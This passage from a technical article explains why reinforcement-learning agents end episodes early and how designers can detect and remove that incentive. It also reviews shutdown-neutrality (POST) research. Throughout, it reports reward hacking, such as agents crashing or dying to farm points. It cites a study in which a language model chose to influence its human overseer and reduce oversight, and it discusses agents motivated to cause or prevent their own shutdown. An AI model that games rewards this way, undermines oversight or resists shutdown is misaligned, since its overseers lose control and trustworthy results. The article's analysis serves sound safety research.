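The last row is the easiest to misread. The best stopping distance for a car under the old CARLA score doesn't depend on the length of the route, and the break-even rate for replaying an easy level doesn't depend on the step budget. An agent that exploits either flaw would end at the same point under every cap. The test can therefore identify the cap as a cause, but an agent whose endings don't move may still be ending episodes on purpose.

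A very short cap can also make an agent look like it is failing when it is on its way to a solution. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that agents in the original experiments, which had no cap, took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. A cap of a few hundred steps would have recorded those first episodes as failures. The paper also warns that short caps can misrepresent agents that often get stuck, and suggests a high cap that is still smaller than the total number of training steps, so that a single stuck episode cannot use up the whole run.

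### How caps changed the Atari record

Atari researchers have the longest experience with how time caps affect scores. In 2017, Machado and colleagues tried to standardise evaluation methods that had become incompatible. They recommended ending episodes only at game over, because the number of lives is game-specific information of doubtful use to the agent. They used the five-minute cap in their own experiments but did not discuss it as a source of disagreement.

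*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* addressed that omission two years later. The study trained two agents, Rainbow and an improved version called Rainbow-IQN, and scored each at three caps. On its scale, random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%.

| Agent and measure | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median game | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
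| Rainbow, mean of all games | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, median game | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN, mean of all games | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The median hardly changes because in most games the agent scores far below the record under any time cap. The mean rises by more than half when the five-minute cap is removed, because in a few games the agent survives almost indefinitely and keeps scoring.

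A designer can easily check for early endings by scoring the same run at two time caps. Suppose a game gives 10 points per minute of survival, and the caps are 5 and 30 minutes. An agent that dies after four minutes scores 40 under both caps, while one that survives scores 50 under the first and 300 under the second. If the score stays flat as the cap grows, the agent has died or stopped scoring, and the designer can check the log to see which.

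Removing the cap caused a problem in *BattleZone*, where a bug in the game can leave an agent in a state in which 20 hours of random actions neither earn a reward nor end the episode. The researchers therefore ended an episode after five minutes without any reward, and set an overall limit of 100 hours. They also judged a published *Atlantis* score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong, since no agent could reach it in thirty minutes. A longer cap would explain it, as it explained the similar score in Hundal and colleagues' comparison. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a limit of 400,000 frames in its *Atlantis* runs, which is almost two hours of play.

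Researchers still haven't agreed on when an episode should end. Thirty minutes is a common cap, but papers treat lost lives differently. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) ends training episodes at the first lost life, while *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) ends them only when all lives are gone. Castro found that this setting can greatly change an agent's score, and recommends that researchers publish every such choice.

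### Make the agent go on

The most direct test is to force the agent past the point where it would have stopped. The designer saves the simulator's state a few steps before the ending, lets the agent end the episode, then returns to the saved state and blocks the action that ended it. Knox and colleagues recommend a version of this test that needs only return estimates. The designer takes an episode with the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the unwanted version has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

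Suppose the delivery robot has failed at step 50 with a cap of 200. Crashing costs 10 from there, and wandering on to the cap costs 15. If the robot can make a second attempt that takes 50 steps and succeeds with probability $q$, going on is worth

$$5q - 15(1-q) = 20q - 15$$

which is better than crashing when $q$ is above 0.25. The designer should therefore run the test with more than one policy in control after the saved state, for instance the agent itself and a stronger agent or a human.

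If crashing scores higher than continuing for both a strong player and the robot itself, the objective rewards quitting regardless of skill. If crashing scores worse than the −5 a strong player with $q$ = 0.5 gets by continuing, but better than the robot's own −15, the objective rewards quitting only because of the robot's limited skill, as it did for the *Road Runner* agent. If the robot would score more by continuing under its own policy but crashes anyway, the reward isn't the cause. The designer should look for a fault in the learning algorithm, such as timeouts counted as endings, or a bias of the kind that Freire and colleagues exposed with their paired tasks.

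Single runs are too noisy for this comparison. With $q$ near 0.25, each continuation returns either 5 or −15, and the designer needs about 75 of them to detect a 2-point difference with reasonable confidence. The designer needs to use actual returns because the agent's value estimates may contain the error that makes it quit. Even actual returns can understate the value of continuing. An agent that has always quit at step 50 has never trained on step 51, so its first continuations will be worse than those it could learn to make. A little extra training with the exit blocked gives a better estimate.

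### Score the real task

The designer also needs a measure of task performance that the agent has not trained on. For the robot, this is the share of parcels delivered. For the CARLA cars, it was route completion, which fell sharply when the teams added their stopping rules, even though the score rose.

Both numbers are necessary. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely added rewards meant to guide the car towards good driving, and only three of those reported the return. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car that collides often has learned badly or has maximised a flawed reward.

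In games, the score often serves as both the reward and the measure of success. In *Bank Heist*, an agent discovered that a bonus reappears whenever it changes level, and it collected the same bonus until time ran out. Its score kept rising, but the researchers note that it failed to reach a good score. Counting the levels completed or the different places visited would have exposed the loop.

A second measure can mislead if it has the same flaw as the first. A robot that crashes after every failure delivers the same number of parcels as one that doesn't, so the designer also has to count crashes.

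### Separate deliberate endings from lack of skill

Unskilled agents often end episodes by accident, and a random policy gives the base rate. In Pommerman, players place bombs and must escape the blast. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) calculates that an agent that has just placed a bomb and moves at random has about a 0.4 probability of killing itself. In a narrow corridor, it has to choose the one correct action at each of nine steps to survive. Accidental deaths should become rarer as the agent learns. If deaths stay common or increase while the return rises, the designer should suspect that dying increases the return.

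A designer can also test whether an agent is responding to the incentive by changing something that doesn't affect it. Fu and colleagues varied how much of its own history Gemini 2.5 Flash saw while playing *Breakout*. In the later half of a run, the model chose to do nothing in 48.8% of its turns when its prompt contained the complete record, and in 0.7% when it contained a short selection of recent and important moments. The scoring was the same in both conditions, so the model wasn't idling for points.

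A high score for quitting doesn't prove that the agent quit to get it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a chapter. It read the file, then stopped without writing anything. The scoring software marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it full marks. The paper classes this as a failure of the scoring software, since the record of the run contains no sign that the agent tried to exploit it. But if a developer used that score as a training reward, it would teach the agent to stop without writing a summary.

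A designer can measure how readily an agent exploits early endings by planting an opportunity to do so. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known loopholes into command-line tasks, so software can detect their use with certainty, without anyone judging the agent's behaviour afterwards. For early endings, the planted loophole could be an exit that gives slightly more reward than doing the task properly. An agent that takes the exit in most episodes, but stops taking it when its reward drops below the value of continuing, is responding to the reward. An agent that ignores the exit may still exploit a flaw that the designer hasn't thought of.

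## What makes ending early stop paying, and what does each remedy cost?

Once a designer knows why an agent ends its episodes early, they can usually fix it with a small change to the reward or to the rules for ending an episode, so that continuing is worth at least as much as stopping. Most such changes have side effects, because the agent adapts to the new rewards too. For example, a harsher penalty for crashing can make a robot stay still, and a bonus for staying in operation can keep it from ever finishing its job.

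The test case is the delivery robot, which loses 0.1 per step and 10 if it crashes. A delivery takes 50 steps and earns 10. The cap is 200 steps and rewards are undiscounted unless the text gives another cap or a discount factor.

### Keep every episode the same length

If a crash no longer ends the episode, the robot lies where it crashed and keeps receiving the step penalty until the cap. Crashing at the start then earns less than wandering, as in the earlier comparison (−30 against −20). The gap is 10 points whatever the cap and whenever the robot crashes, so it never gains by crashing.

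If a delivery doesn't end the episode either, every plan loses the same 20 points to step costs, so the step cost no longer encourages speed. The robot's total reward is −10 whether it delivers at step 50 or step 150. Discounting still gives it some reason to deliver early, since at a discount factor of 0.99 the reward for delivering is worth 6.1 at step 50 and 2.2 at step 150. A designer can also stop the step cost after a delivery but not after a crash. The total is then 5 for delivering at step 50 and −5 for delivering at step 150, while a crash still gives −30.

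Fixed-length episodes also waste computation. If episodes last 200 steps and an untrained robot crashes after 20 on average, 90% of its training data shows it lying still. The developers of the *imitation* library recommend fixed lengths for learning rewards from people, but they acknowledge that varying lengths tend to speed up training, because the agent's actions still matter in more of the steps. *DeepMimic* ends episodes at a fall for the same reason. Without this rule, the early data consists mostly of characters struggling in vain on the ground, and the neural network spends much of its capacity modelling those states.

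The designer can avoid the waste by ending the simulation at the crash and subtracting the remaining step penalties all at once. The penalty for a crash at step $t$ is then $10 + 0.1(T-t)$, which is 30 at the start and falls to 10 at the cap. The totals match those of the robot that waits. Learning may still differ. Kostrikov and colleagues found that training became much less stable when they gave all the reward for the steps after an ending in one lump.

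### Charge more for the crash

A fixed penalty also works if it is at least as large as the step costs the robot could avoid, which total 0.1 × 200 = 20 at the start of an episode. Raising the penalty from 10 to 20 lowers the break-even chance of delivering from 0.4 to zero. A robot that fails at step 50 has only 15 points of step costs left to avoid, so it also carries on. The designer has to raise the penalty along with the cap, because a cap of 1,000 steps needs a penalty of 100.

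A comparison on simulated four-legged robots supports the use of large penalties. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024), the reward at each step is negative, so a robot that falls over avoids the remaining negative rewards. The reward function therefore subtracted a further 200 points when a robot fell or lifted its legs above its body. This penalty led to better task rewards and helped the robots cope with disturbances, whereas reinforcement learning could get stuck in a poor strategy without it.

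The penalty didn't help the other training method in the same study, which improves a policy by calculating how a small change in each action would change the reward. The penalty is a constant, so its slope is zero and it doesn't affect this calculation. Reinforcement learning can use the penalty without a slope, because it estimates the value of each state and lowers its estimates for states that lead to a fall.

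The risk of a large penalty is timidity. Suppose that a robot which sets out either delivers at step 50 or crashes at step 25, and that it can also stand still until the cap, for a return of −20. With a crash penalty of $P$ and a crash probability of $q$, setting out is the better choice if

$$5(1-q) - (2.5+P)\,q > -20 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{25}{7.5+P}$$

The last column of the table gives the same limit for a robot without a step cost, which earns 0 by standing still.

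| Crash penalty | Highest crash risk worth taking, step cost 0.1 | Highest crash risk worth taking, no step cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 33% |
| 100 | 23% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1% |

The step cost gives the robot a reason to crash early, but it also gives it a reason to move. Raising the crash penalty and removing the step cost therefore both push the robot towards standing still. The effect is strongest early in training, when the robot crashes on nearly every attempt. To address this, Knox and colleagues advise starting with a light penalty and raising it as the agent improves.

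Robots in recent work behave as the table predicts. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a legged robot to cross difficult ground at a commanded speed. It ends the episode when the torso touches anything with a force of more than 1 newton, and penalises behaviour that leads to such endings. On very difficult ground, such as balance beams and stepping stones, a robot that learns without a head start often stops short of the obstacle, because stopping avoids a fall. The remedy is a bonus whenever the robot's forward speed is within a set range around the commanded speed.

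*Agile But Safe* (2024) balances its collision penalty with other reward terms from the start. Its four-legged robot loses 100 points for an undesired collision, but it also loses points for stalling and earns its largest rewards by reaching the goal before a set time.

Discounting can produce a different kind of delay. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot gets its main reward only near the end of the episode, for being close to a target, and receives penalties throughout, which are larger when it walks. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. At a discount factor of 0.99, postponing the walk by 150 steps cuts the weight of its penalties by 78%, while the reward still arrives at the same time. A small penalty for waiting far from the target counteracts this.

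Raising the penalty cannot fix a fault in learning. Saunders and colleagues penalized agents for every death on Level 1 of *Road Runner*, but the agents still died occasionally, even though the penalty exceeded anything they could earn.

### Make violations cost future reward

A designer can also use the ending itself as the penalty, without choosing a number of points. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", does this for legged robots that must respect limits on their movements. In the simplest version, the robot loses all future reward as soon as it breaks a limit. *CaT* avoids this version because it can make the robot too conservative and limit its exploration. The robot also learns nothing about how to recover, since every violation ends the episode.

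*CaT* instead gives each violation a probability $\delta$ of ending the future rewards, and this probability grows with the size of the violation. The simulated robot carries on moving, and only the learning algorithm discounts what comes next. If a robot earns $r$ per step and violates a limit by the same amount at every step, its value is

$$V = (1-\delta)(r + \gamma V) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{(1-\delta)\,r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

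With $r = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that respects the limit has a value of 100. A constant violation with $\delta = 0.01$ lowers this to about 50, and one with $\delta = 0.1$ to about 8. The robot therefore gains from every small reduction in the violation.

The signs reverse if the step rewards are negative. With $r = -1$, the robot that respects the limit has a value of −100 and the one with $\delta = 0.1$ has a value of −8, so the delivery robot would break every limit it could to end its negative rewards sooner. Termination works as a penalty only when the return from continuing would be positive.

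### Keep the step rewards in a safe range

For this reason, many designers reward an agent for staying in the episode, often with an *alive bonus*, a small reward for every step before a fall. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows what happens without one, using a simulated pendulum that receives a negative reward at every step. Ending the episode when the pendulum left a permitted region created a false optimum, and training drove the pendulum out of the region to avoid further negative rewards. According to the paper, early termination can help or harm training, and earlier work underrates the danger of combining it with negative rewards.

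An alive bonus that is too large makes the delivery robot wander, as it did when its step reward rose to 0.1. The safe range follows from two comparisons. Let $s$ be the reward per step after the bonus and the step cost are added up. Wandering returns $sT$, which has to be more than the −10 for a crash. It also has to be less than the return for a delivery, $10 + 50s$. Together these give

$$-\frac{10}{T} < s < \frac{10}{T-50}$$

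With a cap of 200, the step reward can be anywhere between −0.05 and about +0.067. The designer could therefore stop the crashing without a bonus by halving the step penalty to just under 0.05. With a cap of 1,000, the range shrinks to roughly ±0.01, which leaves little room to encourage speed or survival. Discounting also puts an upper limit on the step reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, collecting a step reward of $s$ forever is worth 100$s$, so a delivery worth 10 is better only if $s$ is below 0.1.

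*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a challenge to make a simulated skeleton walk with an artificial leg. It reports that the original reward had such a low penalty for not moving that agents were "satisfied with standing still". One team multiplied this penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so that standing still earned slightly below zero and walking at the right speed still earned 10. But if a fall ends the episode without a penalty, this change makes falling better than standing for an agent that can only stand. The team also added other penalties, such as one for stiff knees, but no further rewards, because in earlier trials the agent had pursued positive rewards instead of the task.

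Some robot-walking software uses a cruder method and removes negative step rewards altogether. LeggedGym-Ex, a library for training legged robots, adds up all reward terms at each step and can then clip the total so that it never falls below zero, according to its guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions*. Its *legged robot config* turns this option on by default.

Clipping turns the delivery robot's step penalty into 0, so crashing early no longer saves it from step penalties. If the program also clips the crash penalty, crashing and wandering both return 0, and the robot's only reason not to crash is that it would lose the delivery reward. A robot whose delivery has already failed then has no reason to avoid crashing. The designer can keep the crash penalty by adding it after the clipping.

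Clipping the total reward at zero also prevents a robot from learning from its penalties when they exceed its rewards. Suppose a robot early in training earns 0.2 at a step for partly following its commanded speed and loses 0.9 for jerky movements. Its clipped total is 0. If it becomes smoother and loses only 0.5, the total is still 0, so it gets no credit for the improvement. Once it is skilled enough to earn 0.9, any penalty smaller than that lowers its total. The robot therefore learns to move before it learns to move smoothly. That order may suit the designer, but a robot that never gets past the first stage learns nothing from its penalties.

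### Take the profit out of restarts

Step penalties are not the reason an agent dies to collect the same points again. In the earlier example, each death let the agent replay an easy stretch worth 100 points, which earned it 70 more points than continuing to the harder level would have.

A penalty of 70 points per death cancels this agent's gain, and a penalty of 100 is enough for any agent, even one that earns nothing on the harder level. With the larger penalty, replaying the easy stretch for 3,000 steps earns 2,000 − 1,900 = 100 points, compared with 680 for playing on. But the penalty also applies when the agent dies while trying to make progress. If it earns an average of 60 points on the harder level before dying, it loses 40 points on each attempt, and it does better by stalling at the end of the easy stretch if the game allows that.

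Designers can also restart the agent where it failed, so that it cannot collect the easy points again. The agent then loses almost nothing by dying and may use death as a shortcut, as the Go-Explore agents did when they died to get past hazards in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also gets stuck for the rest of the episode if it restarts in front of an obstacle it cannot pass.

The designer can instead reward each part of the game only once, by giving points only when the agent's score on the current attempt exceeds its best so far. Replaying a part then earns nothing, and the agent isn't penalized for dying or for making a genuine second attempt. The agent needs to see its previous best, though, or it can't tell why the same move sometimes earns points and sometimes doesn't.

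### Give guidance that cancels out

Extra rewards for progress help an agent that would otherwise rarely reach its goal, but they can also make it prefer the wrong ending. Designers commonly reward the agent at every step for how good its current state looks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot, compares this *direct* shaping with a form that rewards only improvement. If the delivery robot got up to 8 points per step for being near the customer's door, it would stop outside and collect 8 points at each remaining step instead of delivering.

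Paying for improvement avoids this. It is the potential-based shaping described earlier, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults in shaped rewards to additions of other kinds, which can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Over an episode that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$, the additions sum to

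$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy starts in the same state, so the last term doesn't affect the ranking, but the first term does if the agent can choose where the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

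Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between two endings. One gives no reward and the other gives 100. The designer has carelessly assigned a potential of 1,000 to the worthless ending and 10 to the good one, and the starting state has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Ending | Reward | Total with leftover potential | Total with potential set to zero |
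|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Good | 100 | 110 | 100 |

The agent heads for the worthless ending until the designer sets the potential of both endings to zero.

Grześ notes that this condition is easy to get slightly wrong. In his PhD thesis, he had set the *extra reward* for the step into the goal to zero, rather than the goal's potential. Under that rule, the last step doesn't subtract the potential gained so far, so the delivery robot could drive to the door, crash there and keep the 8 points it had gained on the way.

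He also describes a two-agent game whose endings give rewards of 10, 9 and −10. In this game, a large enough potential on the worst ending creates a new *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The potential has to be zero at every real ending, including those the designer didn't plan. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a potential learned during training won't become zero there by itself, so the designer has to set it to zero. For bonuses that change over time, such as rewards for exploring new states, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restores the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the last step of each episode.

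A timeout that exists only in training is an exception. At such a timeout, Pardo and colleagues' rule adds the estimated value of the next state, which in a shaped task is already lower by that state's potential. The potential therefore has to keep its normal value, or the robot loses those points twice.

Setting the potential to zero at every ending also weakens the guidance from shaping. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. With the potential zeroed, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. The paper instead leaves the potentials in place, giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for faster learning.

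A bad ending can also look attractive in the short run. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. Its potential is −0.9 before it has the coffee and −1.0 afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and moves the agent to a potential of zero, which gives it an extra reward of 0.9 or 1.0. The guarantee still holds, because an agent that wanders without coffee receives 0.09 at every step, which also adds up to 0.9 at the paper's discount factor of 0.9. But an agent that has just begun to learn gets a large immediate reward for breaking things and a small one for carrying on. The paper notes that the designer can't give good and bad endings different potentials, because the proof assumes that all endings have the same one.

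### Train agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts

The remedies so far adjust the reward of a particular task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and several co-workers have instead proposed changing what agents learn to prefer, so that they have no preference about when a run ends. They are concerned with shutdown, which an agent may have an incentive to prevent or cause, as described earlier. An agent that gains from a shorter run might behave badly on purpose so that people switch it off.

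Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is one complete run. Such an agent prefers a good ten-step run to a bad ten-step run, but has no preference between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run. They define preference by behaviour alone, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

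They tested the idea on a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays the end. The best short run collects the coin worth 2, and the best long run collects the coin worth 3. An ordinary agent learns to press the button almost every time.

To remove this preference, they let the agent play the same grid many times in a series and pay less for a length that it has chosen often. In the $i$-th run of a series, a coin of value $c$ gives the reward

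$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ counts the earlier runs in the series that had the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the chosen length, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.9. Suppose the agent has chosen the short run four times in a row. In the fifth run, the factor in front is 0.9² = 0.81 for another short run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a long one. The agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random, with equal probabilities, and then collect as much as it can in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues prove this for every series of more than one run.

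They measure two qualities. *Neutrality* is 1 if an agent with two available lengths chooses each half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They tested the networks on 200 grids not used in training, and the language model on 1,000 new multiple-choice versions of the task.

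| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based agent, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The neutral networks collected a larger share of the coins on new grids than the ordinary networks did, although they did worse on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random kept the neutral networks from memorising the training grids. The method needs training algorithms that can learn random choices, which rules out standard Q-learning. The language model also took much longer to become fully useful than it did with the ordinary reward.

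Neutrality in this form would not stop the delivery robot from crashing early, because a robot that chooses at random between crashing immediately and running to the cap crashes about half the time. Thornley and colleagues rely on a further step for agents in the real world, where no plan makes the length of a run certain. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST together with some other conditions implies *Neutrality+*. An agent with this property compares two plans at each possible run length, adds up the results and ignores how likely each plan makes each length.

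Suppose the robot's run lasts either 1 step or 200, and a delivery doesn't end it. Driving carefully carries a 1% risk of crashing at the first step, and otherwise returns −15 on average, because the robot delivers half the time. Driving at a wall causes a crash with probability 99%, and otherwise returns −20. An ordinary robot compares the averages:

- careful driving: 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × (−15) = −14.95
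- driving at the wall: 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−20) = −10.1

It therefore drives at the wall. A robot with Neutrality+ instead adds −10 and −15 for careful driving, which gives −25, and −10 and −20 for the wall, which gives −30. It drives carefully because −25 is the higher total. The gain from a shorter run no longer counts, so the robot has no reason to crash.

No experiment has yet shown that agents trained for neutrality also acquire Neutrality+. Cullen and colleagues came closest, with 100 prompts in which Llama could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer promised a higher expected reward but reduced human oversight, while not doing so kept the oversight and gave a higher reward for any given length. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer in 91% of cases and the neutral model in 47%. For a model with Neutrality+, the figure should be close to zero. The 47% looks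 more like the random choice between options that the model had learned in training.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent that is neutral about length gives up whatever it could have achieved with more time, a loss the paper calls a *safety tax*. In the coin grid, the neutral agent collects 2.5 coins on average and the ordinary agent 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1, because that measure only compares runs of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins, but it is never more than half of the best total, because an agent that chooses the long run half the time still collects at least half of that total on average. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, and plan to test whether agents with Neutrality+ lose less.

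Other critics doubt that the neutrality would last. POST leaves gaps in the agent's preferences, which can lead it into bad trades. It might swap a short run with two coins for a long run, and then swap the long run for a short run with one coin, because it has no preference between the options in either trade. It would end up with something it likes less than what it started with. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with such gaps will tend to bind or modify themselves until the gaps close, which would end the neutrality. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems showing that an agent with gaps can follow a choice rule that protects it from any sequence of decisions that would force it into a loss. The theorems show that the agent doesn't need to close the gaps, but they don't show that training would leave them open.

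Thornley and colleagues also discuss *utility indifference*, an older proposal that corrects the agent's reward so that shutting down is always worth as much as carrying on. If the delivery robot has failed at step 50 and expects to lose another 15 points, it would also lose 15 points if it were shut down then, so it would gain nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. They object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working.

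### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause of the early ending | Remedy | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step costs add up to more than the crash penalty | Episodes of equal length | Wasted simulation, no reward for speed |
| Step costs add up to more than the crash penalty | Crash penalty at least as large as the remaining step costs | The agent refuses to move |
| Step costs add up to more than the crash penalty | Smaller step cost or alive bonus | The agent stalls until the cap |
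| Penalties swamp a beginner's rewards | Clip each step's total at zero | Penalties teach nothing at first |
| Training counts timeouts as endings | Add the next state's estimated value at a timeout | Poor estimates for states the agent never reaches |
| A restart offers the same points again | Charge for deaths, restart at the point of failure, or pay for each part once | The agent avoids hard levels or uses deaths as shortcuts |
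| Penalties multiply the whole score | CARLA's new formula, or infractions per kilometre | Repeated infractions cost little |
| An ending keeps its shaping potential | Set the potential to zero at every real ending | Weaker guidance |
| A learned reward has the wrong sign | Learn a reward for the time after the ending, or fix the episode length | The algorithm must tell endings from timeouts, or simulation is wasted |
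| A missing test result earns full marks | Treat a missing result as a failure | Honest runs that get cut off also fail |
| The agent gains from the length of a run as such | Train for neutrality about length | The agent forgoes the benefits of longer runs |
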